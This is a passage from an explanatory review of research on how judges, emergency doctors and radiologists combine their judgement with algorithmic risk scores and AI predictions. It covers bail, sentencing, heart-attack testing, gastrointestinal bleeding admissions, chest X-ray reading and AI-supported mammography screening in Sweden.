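The two studies overlap less than their conclusions suggest. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score, so Angelova and colleagues can't tell whether it helped, and those judges might have done even worse without it. The Dane County trial tests whether seeing the score helps judges, but it can only set limits on how well the score would have done alone.

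Where the studies do overlap, their findings are compatible because they used different methods to set the score's cut-off. In the city, researchers adjusted the cut-off until the score released as many people as the judge did. In Dane County, researchers kept the county's cut-off, at which the score recommended cash bail far more often than the judge set it. A score that ranks defendants better than a judge can still perform worse than the judge if its cut-off is too low.

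A different cut-off would not necessarily have fixed the Dane County score, which distinguished poorly between people who would and wouldn't come back to court. The city's score was built and tested on local defendants and performed nearly as well as a modern model. The judges also had different information. City judges decided from a file, and the prosecutor was almost never at the hearing, while in Dane County lawyers for both sides had access to the assessment and could argue about it.

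The average result also depends on how many judges use the score well. If only one in ten Dane County commissioners did, the average would look much the same as if none did.

A decisive comparison would need a court with many judges. It would randomise which cases come with a score, as in Dane County, and compare each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate, as in the city. It would need thousands of cases per judge, because the city's average of about 600 was too few to grade individuals. The score would have to predict well locally, and the decision would have to be one that affects behaviour, such as detention. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a trial could also include a group in which the algorithm decides alone. A court might accept this for defendants with very low scores, because the algorithm would release them and their conduct could then be observed instead of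 estimated.

### Recommendations, blame and elections

A recommendation turns a risk score, which is only a prediction, into advice for the judge. Whoever chooses the cut-off can make that advice lenient or harsh without changing the score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a policy change in Kentucky to separate the recommendation from the score.

Judges there already had a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated the risk. Decisions not to set money bail then rose by 50% for these defendants, relative to the trend among high-risk ones. Since the recommendation added no information, the rise suggests that judges were also responding to something else.

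That 50% is the effect of the whole policy, which also required judges to consider the prediction. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants close to the cut-off. Albright also looked at people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors. Judges would hardly need a score to see that these people were low-risk, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

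Albright's explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a bad outcome when a recommendation supports their decision. The study doesn't observe blame directly, but other evidence fits. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges had probably not learned anything new about the score's accuracy in those weeks, but a visible mistake could do them more harm just before the vote.

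Agreement with an algorithm is therefore a poor measure of whether judges trust it or use it well, and the officials who set a cut-off can shift bail decisions even if the score gives judges no new information.

### Sentencing in Virginia and the wider evidence

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations. Age, marriage and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the score implied. Black offenders received longer ones, which may reflect racial bias.

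Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Like the New York simulations, this one relies on imputed outcomes for people the judges locked up. Judges also have aims in sentencing that the score doesn't measure, so a judge who is lenient with a young offender may still understand the risk correctly.

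Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research from several fields and concluded that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their forecasts in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

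Risk score recommendations had larger effects on decisions than on outcomes, where the effects were modest. Kentucky's recommendations changed bail decisions considerably, as did the switch from release to detention advice in the mid-Atlantic city. In Dane County, commissioners changed many of their decisions about people with high scores, but the rate of new crime did not change.

The review also finds little sign that judges rely too heavily on scores, partly because the Virginia score's influence faded over time. This somewhat eases concerns about automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine without thinking. But most judges in the mid-Atlantic court would have done better to defer more often. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule about overrides will suit every judge. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the score would first have to identify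 them, and 37,855 cases were not enough to do so.

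## Emergency doctors and the testing of patients for heart attack

The selective labels problem also affects audits of medical testing, because untested patients have no test results. But patients' later health is often on record, and an undiagnosed heart attack tends to leave signs there. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used those signs to audit 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked American hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. They found that doctors tested many patients who had little to gain from it and failed to test others who had a lot to gain. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2022.

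### The choice in the emergency department

A heart attack here means a new blockage in one of the arteries that supply the heart. Doctors who find it quickly can open the artery with a stent, a small metal tube, or route blood around the blockage with bypass surgery. Randomised trials have shown that prompt treatment saves lives. But the symptoms can be as mild as a squeezing feeling in the chest, breathlessness or nausea, and acid reflux, a virus or a strained muscle can cause them too.

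| Test | How it works | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | Records the heart's electrical activity | Raises or lowers suspicion |
| Troponin test | Measures a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood | Raises or lowers suspicion |
| Stress test, about $4,000 | Monitors the heart while exercise or a drug makes it work harder | Suggests a blockage, which catheterisation must confirm |
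| Catheterisation, about $28,000 | A cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays | Confirms a blockage and allows the cardiologist to insert a stent at once |

Doctors order an ECG or a troponin test at the slightest suspicion because both are cheap and safe. The audit concerns the two expensive tests. One of them, catheterisation, can also damage an artery or the kidneys, or cause a stroke. From here on, "testing" means either of these two tests.

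Doctors tested patients after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Mullainathan and Obermeyer count these tests as positive, reasoning that a cardiologist would not put a patient through emergency catheterisation without intending to treat any blockage. They left out of the study patients aged 80 or over and those with illnesses such as advanced cancer or dementia, who might be too frail to benefit.

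### When a test is worth doing

In simplified form, a test is worth doing if

p × (B − S) > C,

where p is the chance that the test finds a blockage, B is the value of the health that treatment would save, S is the cost of treatment and C is the cost of the test. Over-testing means testing patients for whom the left side is smaller than C. Under-testing means leaving out patients for whom it is larger.

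Health economists have usually blamed over-testing on incentives. A doctor who is paid for each test will act as if C were lower than it is and test some patients whose risk is too low to justify it. But if that doctor forecasts p accurately, the patients at highest risk will still get tests. A doctor who misjudges p can test low-risk patients and also fail to test high-risk ones. Evidence of both errors in the same hospital therefore points to poor forecasts rather than incentives alone.

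### Why the model doesn't decide who was right

To estimate p, Mullainathan and Obermeyer combined gradient-boosted trees, the method used in the New York bail study, with LASSO, a type of regression that keeps only the most useful inputs. The model could use 16,405 inputs, all available when the patient arrived, including age, the main symptom, and diagnoses and laboratory results from the previous two years. The researchers trained it on three quarters of the patients and report most results for the remaining quarter.

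The model learned mainly from patients doctors had chosen to test, which made its predictions for untested patients unreliable. In the held-out data, doctors' own tests found 266 blockages. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients doctors had not tested would find 2,738. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. The doctors had talked to these patients, examined them and in many cases read their ECGs, and the model had none of that information.

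In the appendix to their 2021 study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked how much one piece of this private information, the ECG, mattered. About 29% of patients had an ECG on file, and the researchers trained a deep-learning model to read the traces. Adding the ECG lowered the predicted risk for nearly 98% of these patients, including every untested patient in the highest-risk group. The original model had overestimated their risk, and an auditor who trusted it would have accused doctors of mistakes they didn't make. The correction was often modest, though, since about three quarters of those untested patients stayed in the highest-risk group.

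For this reason, the researchers used the model only to pick out groups of patients where doctors might have gone wrong. They then judged the doctors' decisions by the test results of tested patients and by the health of untested patients over the following weeks and months. A poor model could make such an audit miss some errors, but it couldn't make a good decision look like a bad one, because the evidence of error comes from the patients' outcomes.

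### Tests with little chance of finding anything

The table divides tested patients in the held-out data into five equal groups by predicted risk. The last column covers all patients at that level of risk, tested or not.

| Predicted risk | Tests that found a blockage | Cost per year of life gained | Share of patients whom doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
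| Middle | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |
| All | 14.6% | $89,714 | 2.9% |

Health economists often treat $150,000 per year of life gained as the most a test should cost. Testing looks worthwhile on average by that standard, but the average obscures wasteful testing of lower-risk patients because about 60% of the positive results come from the highest-risk group. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer ranked individual tests by predicted risk, 62% of them cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

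This part of the audit is fairly reliable because every patient in it had the test. However, it assumes that prompt treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by 25%, a figure from clinical trials. Assuming 20% or 30% instead changes the costs but doesn't move any of the five groups across the $150,000 threshold.

Stress tests were especially poor value. Even in the highest-risk group they cost $465,476 per life-year, and the researchers conclude that the hospital would have done better to abandon them than to use them as it did.

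### High-risk patients who went untested

Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group. To find out whether the untested patients needed a test, Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted how many died, had a cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm, or received a late diagnosis of heart attack within 30 days. They accepted a late diagnosis only if a troponin test confirmed it, since hospitals can have financial reasons to record a more serious condition.

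Decision rules in emergency medicine recommend considering a test when the 30-day rate of such events exceeds 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, which doesn't justify testing everyone, but 8.3% in the two highest of ten risk bands. These two bands contain just under 1% of untested patients, with roughly 45 events in 540 visits. That is a small number of events, but a 2% rate would produce only about 11.

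The doctors might have recognised the danger but judged the patients too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at patients whom doctors seemed not to have suspected of having a heart problem. A doctor who suspects one will order an ECG and a troponin test even for someone who can't have surgery, because the results guide medication and monitoring. Yet among patients in the top quarter of risk, 19% had neither an expensive test nor an ECG, and 41% had neither an expensive test nor a troponin test. The event rate was 4.3% among those without an ECG and 6.6% among those without a troponin test.

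The troponin result is stronger than the ECG result. In the appendix, which groups patients slightly differently, the rate for those without an ECG is 4.2% with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the 2% threshold is within the margin of error. Both rates are below the 7.5% for all untested patients in the same risk group, which suggests that doctors had some good reasons for not testing high-risk patients.

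### Comparing shifts

These events show that some untested patients were in danger, but not that a test would have helped them. To find out whether testing helped, the researchers used a natural experiment. Patients arriving at the emergency department first see a triage team, mostly nurses, who assess how urgent each case is. Some teams are more likely than others to notice that a patient is sweating, for example, and tell the doctor, so testing rates varied between shifts. Patients couldn't choose which team would be on duty, which made their assignment to teams quasi-random.

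Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared 3,951 shifts, adjusting for hour, day of the week and time of year. Patients on shifts with high and low testing rates were similar in age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease. Arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to the average patient's health. But for patients in the highest-risk group, mortality over the next year was 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of 32%.

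A triage team that prompts more tests might also be more attentive in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general should have helped other patients too, and they found no such benefit. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the sickest patients may have the most to gain from an attentive nurse.

The estimated fall in deaths, 2.5 points, is also probably too large. By another of the study's estimates, the highest-testing quarter of shifts tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients and the lowest-testing quarter tested 5.8%. If that gap produced the fall in deaths, about 26 extra tests per 100 patients prevented 2.5 deaths. Fewer than half of the tests in this group lead to treatment, so every four or five treatments would have saved a life. The study's own cost calculations assume that a fifth of heart attacks are fatal and that treatment reduces the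 harm by a quarter, which works out at one life saved for every 20 treatments. A smaller benefit would be consistent with the data, since the underlying estimate is only about twice its standard error.

The number of patients who should have been tested but weren't is even less certain. Depending on the assumptions, it is between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number doctors tested. In their slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan prefer the cautious end of the range. For every 100 tests doctors do now, they would keep 38 and add 16 for patients whom doctors miss. The hospital would do about half as many tests, and the cost per life-year would fall from $89,714 to $59,390.

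### How doctors misjudge the risk

One explanation is that doctors use too simple a model of risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a series of LASSO models to predict test results, each with access to more facts than the last. The model that best predicted the results used 224 facts, while the one that best matched doctors' decisions used only 49. The extra facts in the larger model helped predict which tests would find a blockage but had no detectable relation to whom doctors tested.

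Doctors weighted most of the 49 facts about right. Their errors came largely from the many small signals that the simple model omits. About 74% of the high-risk untested patients belonged to the fifth of patients whose risk the simple model understated most. In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued nearly the opposite, that people do worse than formulas because they make their judgements too complicated. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that modern methods can find complex patterns that the older formulas couldn't. But their comparison covers only recorded facts, and doctors may also use a lot of information that the hospital doesn't record.

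Doctors also gave some facts too much weight. At the same predicted risk, patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients, a very large difference when the overall testing rate is 2.9%. Chest pain is a real warning sign, and it was the main complaint of 691 of the 1,069 patients whom the hospital treated for a blockage. The other 378 had different main complaints, including abdominal pain in 16 cases and nosebleeds in two.

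Mullainathan and Obermeyer connect this to two ideas from psychology. People pay too much attention to what is vivid or immediately noticeable (salient), such as a patient's symptoms and age. They also overestimate the chance of a condition when a case fits its stereotype. Chest pain is about nine times as common among patients with a blockage as among emergency patients in general, so it brings heart attacks to mind in a way that dizziness doesn't. When the researchers separated stereotypical symptoms from others, they found that the stereotypical ones explained most of the extra testing. Doctors gave too little weight to old laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance.

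In an analysis the researchers describe as exploratory, tested patients with chest pain were 2.8 percentage points more likely to have a blockage than those without it who had the same predicted risk. The difference is only borderline significant, but some of the extra testing may have been justified.

Experience seems to help doctors decide whom to test. Doctors who finished training longer ago tested fewer patients overall but more of those at the highest risk. This is a correlation, and experienced doctors may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

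### Why paying for fewer tests can backfire

A health insurer that sees this waste might pay doctors less for each test, or reward them for ordering fewer. Either change raises C in the inequality above, as the doctor sees it, so the doctor stops testing the patients who seem least likely to have a blockage. Those patients have the least to gain from testing if the doctor's forecasts are accurate, but otherwise they will include some high-risk patients who don't have chest pain.

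Shifts that tested less cut testing almost as sharply for the highest-risk patients as for the lowest-risk. The highest-testing quarter of shifts tested 3.0% of the lowest-risk patients and the lowest-testing quarter tested 0.4%, a drop of 87% that saved money. But testing of the highest-risk patients also fell from 32.3% to 5.8%, a drop of 82%. The stricter bail judges in New York likewise jailed additional defendants from across the range of risk.

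Weekends provide similar evidence. A patient who arrives on a Friday or Saturday would normally have the test the next day, when many hospitals have no specialist staff on site. In records from Medicare, the US government's insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, these patients were 18% less likely to get a test than patients arriving on other days. The reduction was 18% for the lowest-risk fifth of patients and 20% for the highest-risk tenth.

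None of these comparisons involves a change in doctors' pay, and a doctor responding to payment might choose whom to test more carefully than a hospital short of weekend staff. Still, in every comparison, when testing fell, it fell for high-risk and low-risk patients alike. Mullainathan and Obermeyer propose linking payment to each patient's predicted risk, or giving doctors the prediction during treatment so that they can combine it with their own observations.

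### One hospital and old data

A single teaching hospital may not be typical, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated the main analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients nationwide between 2009 and 2013. They classed 53% of tests as wasteful, and estimated that there were at least 18% as many missing tests as tests performed. These figures resemble the hospital's, but insurance claims contain no ECG or troponin results, so the researchers couldn't check whether doctors had suspected a heart problem in the untested patients.

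Currie and MacLeod (2016) reported a similar pattern in decisions about caesarean sections. Their paper, *Diagnosing Expertise*, separates doctors' skill at performing the surgery from their skill at deciding who needs it. They found that better decisions would improve birth outcomes by reducing caesareans among low-risk mothers and increasing them among high-risk ones.

The age of the data is a more serious problem. American hospitals have since adopted more sensitive troponin tests, which may catch some of the kinds of heart attack that doctors missed in 2010–2015. But 41% of the patients in the top quarter of risk had neither a troponin test nor one of the expensive tests, and a more sensitive test can't help patients who don't get it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer acknowledge that a randomised trial would provide stronger evidence than theirs. The trial would show doctors the predictions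 for a random half of patients, and would need to follow both halves long enough to compare deaths as well as testing rates.

### What doctors know that a score leaves out

The heart attack study identifies what doctors get wrong. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) asked instead whether doctors' decisions contain useful information that an algorithm lacks, which can be true even if the algorithm is more accurate overall. They studied 3,617 patients who came to one of three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient to hospital.

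The standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure, pulse and fainting. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital within 30 days.

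| Who goes into hospital | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing admission who get it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The simple cut-offs are right more often than the doctors, but accuracy alone is a poor guide, as the last row shows. A cut-off of 7 is right most often, yet using it would send home 27% of the patients who need to be in hospital. Doctors admit many patients needlessly so that they miss almost none who need to be there.

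Alur and colleagues looked for private information by pairing patients who were identical on all nine facts and swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair. If doctors know nothing useful beyond those facts, a swap should be as likely to correct an error as to create one. Formally, they tested whether the outcome Y is independent of the decision D given the recorded facts X.

Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse and two made them better. The rest made no difference, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. So in 42 of the 44 pairs where a swap mattered, the doctors had admitted the right patient. Chance would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a thousand tries. The doctors may have used information that isn't part of the score, such as whether a patient was taking blood-thinning drugs, which make bleeding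 more dangerous.

This is strong evidence that doctors know something the nine facts leave out, although a model with access to the full medical record might be able to use the information about blood thinners too. Admission can also affect the measured outcome, because only a patient in hospital can receive the urgent treatment that counts as proof of need. The researchers argue that this problem is limited, because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment and the data include patients who went home and came back.

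Doctors' extra knowledge was hard to convert into better forecasts. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) followed up on the same patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They sorted the patients into seven groups within which a simple decision tree could no longer tell patients apart. Doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes within the groups, but adding those decisions to the model reduced its average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

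The benefit was easier to see when the researchers used doctors selectively. One simulated policy left decisions to doctors in one of the seven groups and automated the other six, which made up 86% of cases. It reduced the admission rate among patients who didn't need hospital care from 77% to 54%. But it caught 97.4% of the patients who did need it, below the guidelines' minimum of 99%, so Alur and colleagues warn that it may not be suitable for real emergency departments. A more cautious policy automated only the highest-risk group, 7.6% of cases, by admitting everyone in it. Its results were identical to the doctors' because they had admitted all of those patients too.

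## Radiologists, their differences in skill, and AI as a second reader

When emergency doctors suspect pneumonia, they usually order a chest X-ray, and a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, reports what it shows. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2021, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022), Chan, Gentzkow and Yu compared 3,199 radiologists who read 4,663,840 chest X-rays for the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals between October 1999 and September 2015. They assessed the radiologists against one another and against their patients' later health, and no AI read the images.

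X-rays generally go to whichever radiologist is on call, so assignment is quasi-random. Even so, a patient's chance of a pneumonia diagnosis was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. As with strict and lenient judges, the gap could come from differences in caution, meaning readiness to treat on weaker evidence, or in skill at telling who is ill.

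### Telling skill from caution

Selective labels are a problem here for patients who were treated. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to say whether they had pneumonia. But a patient who goes home untreated with pneumonia will usually get worse and come back, so Chan and colleagues counted a miss whenever a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next ten days.

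Suppose radiologist A diagnoses 8 patients in 100 and misses 2. Radiologist B is equally skilled but more cautious, and diagnoses 12 similar patients. B's four extra diagnoses may catch one or both of the cases A missed, or neither, but they can't create a new miss. Luck aside, if B misses 3, B must be worse at ranking patients by risk. In general, for two equally skilled radiologists with diagnosis rates P and miss rates FN,

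−1 ≤ (FN_B − FN_A) ÷ (P_B − P_A) ≤ 0.

This rule does not hold in the veterans' data. Across radiologists, every ten additional diagnoses were associated with about three additional misses, a ratio of +0.29. Patients assigned to a radiologist with a high diagnosis rate were more likely to go home with untreated pneumonia. Assignment was not perfectly random at every site, but the ratio was slightly higher, +0.34, at the 44 of 104 sites where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists.

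A missed case of pneumonia enters the data only if the patient returns to a veterans' facility and a doctor there recognises it. The findings held when the researchers looked only at patients who relied heavily on veterans' hospitals, and when they counted only pneumonia serious enough for a hospital stay. Measured skill also depends on how well radiologists describe what they see, because the emergency doctor uses their report to make the final diagnosis.

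### Why a uniform guideline can do harm

To measure how much skill matters, Chan and colleagues built a model in which each radiologist forms an imperfect impression of how ill the patient is and diagnoses pneumonia if the impression is strong enough. Skill is the correlation between impression and reality. It averaged 0.85, and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Caution is β, the harm a radiologist attaches to a missed case relative to a needless diagnosis. A radiologist who wants to minimise expected harm should diagnose whenever

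probability of pneumonia > 1 ÷ (1 + β).

The average β was 6.7, so a 13% chance of pneumonia was enough.

In simulations, giving every radiologist the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving every radiologist the same β reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on misses.

These percentages matter for policy because health officials often set a common standard when they see doctors treating similar patients differently. This can go wrong, as in an invented example where five of 100 patients have pneumonia. A highly skilled radiologist can pick out all five. A less skilled one can only narrow them down to 20 patients, four of whom have pneumonia, while the fifth case is among the other 80. Each of the 20 has a 20% risk, which is above the 13% bar, so this radiologist is right to diagnose them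 all. If a guideline then requires every radiologist to diagnose 10 patients in 100, the less skilled one has to choose 10 of the 20 more or less at random.

| | Diagnosed | Needless diagnoses | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled, own judgement | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Less skilled, own judgement | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| Less skilled, following the guideline | 10 | 8 | 3 |

The guideline avoids eight needless diagnoses but leads to two more missed cases. When a missed case counts 6.7 times as much as a needless diagnosis, the two missed cases outweigh the eight diagnoses avoided.

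In their simulation, Chan and colleagues also found that even the best single standard for all radiologists left patients worse off than they already were. An official who wrongly assumed that all radiologists were equally skilled would have expected a modest improvement. The result depends on officials weighing the two errors roughly as radiologists do. If officials cared much more about overuse of antibiotics, a common standard could be worthwhile.

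Raising skill helped far more. Pairing radiologists at random and combining their impressions closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. That figure is an upper limit because the calculation treats the two radiologists' errors as unrelated, and colleagues looking at the same image may well be misled by the same shadow.

### An AI that outperformed most radiologists

An AI could supply that second impression at almost no cost. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, earlier version 2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals.

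The AI was CheXpert, a deep-learning model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each of 14 common findings from the image alone. A radiologist normally also has the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a pale patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while its absence makes cancer more likely.

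Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's history, and all three together. For every patient they gave a probability for each possible finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists saw different patients in each condition. Others read the same 60 patients under all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart so they would forget their earlier answers. A third group read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

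Agarwal and colleagues scored answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists on each of the 324 cases. Every case therefore has a reference answer, which avoids the selective labels problem. But the experiment measures agreement with experts, not with a biopsy or an autopsy, so an AI that detected something all five had missed would get a lower score for it.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history did, so radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

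The radiologists' probabilities moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The predictions helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident. Someone who combines evidence correctly can't do worse on average by having more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

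### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologist's reasoning in terms of odds, as Rambachan did for the New York judges. In simplified form,

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before seeing it).

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which the evidence should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only the information the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading.

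The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view (b was smaller than d), which the study calls automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of a finding, or odds of 1. The AI's prediction alone would multiply the odds by 4. But it is based mostly on a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed, so it should multiply them by only 1.5, giving a probability of 60%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as entirely new evidence but gives it half weight (b = ½, d = 1) multiplies the odds by the square root of 4, which is 2, and ends up at 67%, which is too high even though the radiologist underweighted the AI.

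Telling doctors to trust the AI more would make this case worse, because giving the double-counted evidence full weight leads to 80%. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, underweighting alone makes an AI less useful but never harmful, while double counting can turn a good decision into a bad one.

### Assigning a case to the radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide cases between radiologists and AI, given how radiologists actually behaved, weighing errors against the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases were best left to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own evidence correctly, a hospital would let the AI handle the cases in which it was confident, to save time, and always show radiologists the AI's predictions for the rest.

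This conclusion applies to how radiologists use AI now. When the researchers assumed that radiologists could avoid both mistakes, the calculation assigned many more cases to radiologists and AI together. Training might reduce the mistakes somewhat, but the participants had already studied 50 example predictions and read about the AI's accuracy, and about 60% had used AI tools before. The experiment also used old cases, with no patient at risk, and a model from 2019. A better model would probably increase the number of cases worth automating, but it would not stop radiologists from double counting.

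Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar result in an online fact-checking experiment. People again gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement and, to a lesser extent, because they underrated the AI. They also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from automating the confident cases.

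The average effect of zero also hides differences between radiologists. According to Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?*, a further analysis of the chest X-ray data, published in *Nature Medicine*, found that the AI helped some radiologists and interfered with the work of others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used hospital records to study scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses were probably mistakes, but treatment may have cleared some clots by then, and patients who have a second scan are not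 a random sample.

An AI prediction may even weaken the radiologist's own contribution. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, another chest X-ray experiment, radiologists working without AI benefited most from the clinical history in the cases where it should have helped most. When they also saw the AI's prediction, this pattern reversed. That is a serious problem for the usual division of labour, in which the person is supposed to supply the context.

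But the form of the advice seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes an experiment with 99 physicians and 20 cases. Physicians who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning tended to be more accurate than those who saw only a list of possible diagnoses and those who had no AI. A plausible reason is that written reasoning, unlike a bare probability, lets a doctor check whether the AI is relying on something the doctor has already taken into account.

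### The second reading in Swedish breast screening

AI can be used differently in breast screening, because many programmes already have two readers. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial of an AI-supported alternative.

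According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software assessed each mammogram, sent it to either one radiologist or two, and helped them detect cancers. The AI therefore replaced the second radiologist only for the mammograms it sent to a single reader.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work. If 100 examinations would otherwise need 200 readings, a 44% cut leaves 112, or about 88 examinations with one human reader and 12 with two.

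Radiologists in the AI group had less work and found more cancers. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the accuracy figures.

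| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The 12% reduction in the last row reflects about 82 cancers against 93 and is not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse than double reading, and it did.

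Together with the interval cancers, the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% implies that screening caught about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. The other group had too few additional interval cancers to account for most of this difference. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to treatment they don't need. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics in the AI group, which suggests that at least some of the earlier diagnoses were useful. It will take longer to establish whether they save lives.

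### Why the Swedish arrangement worked

In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI could improve a diagnosis only by changing a radiologist's mind. In Sweden, the software's assessment automatically determined how many radiologists would read each examination, so it reduced their work regardless of how well they used its advice. It also directed their attention to the examinations most likely to need it, whereas in ordinary double reading, radiologists put as much effort into plainly normal examinations as into the others.

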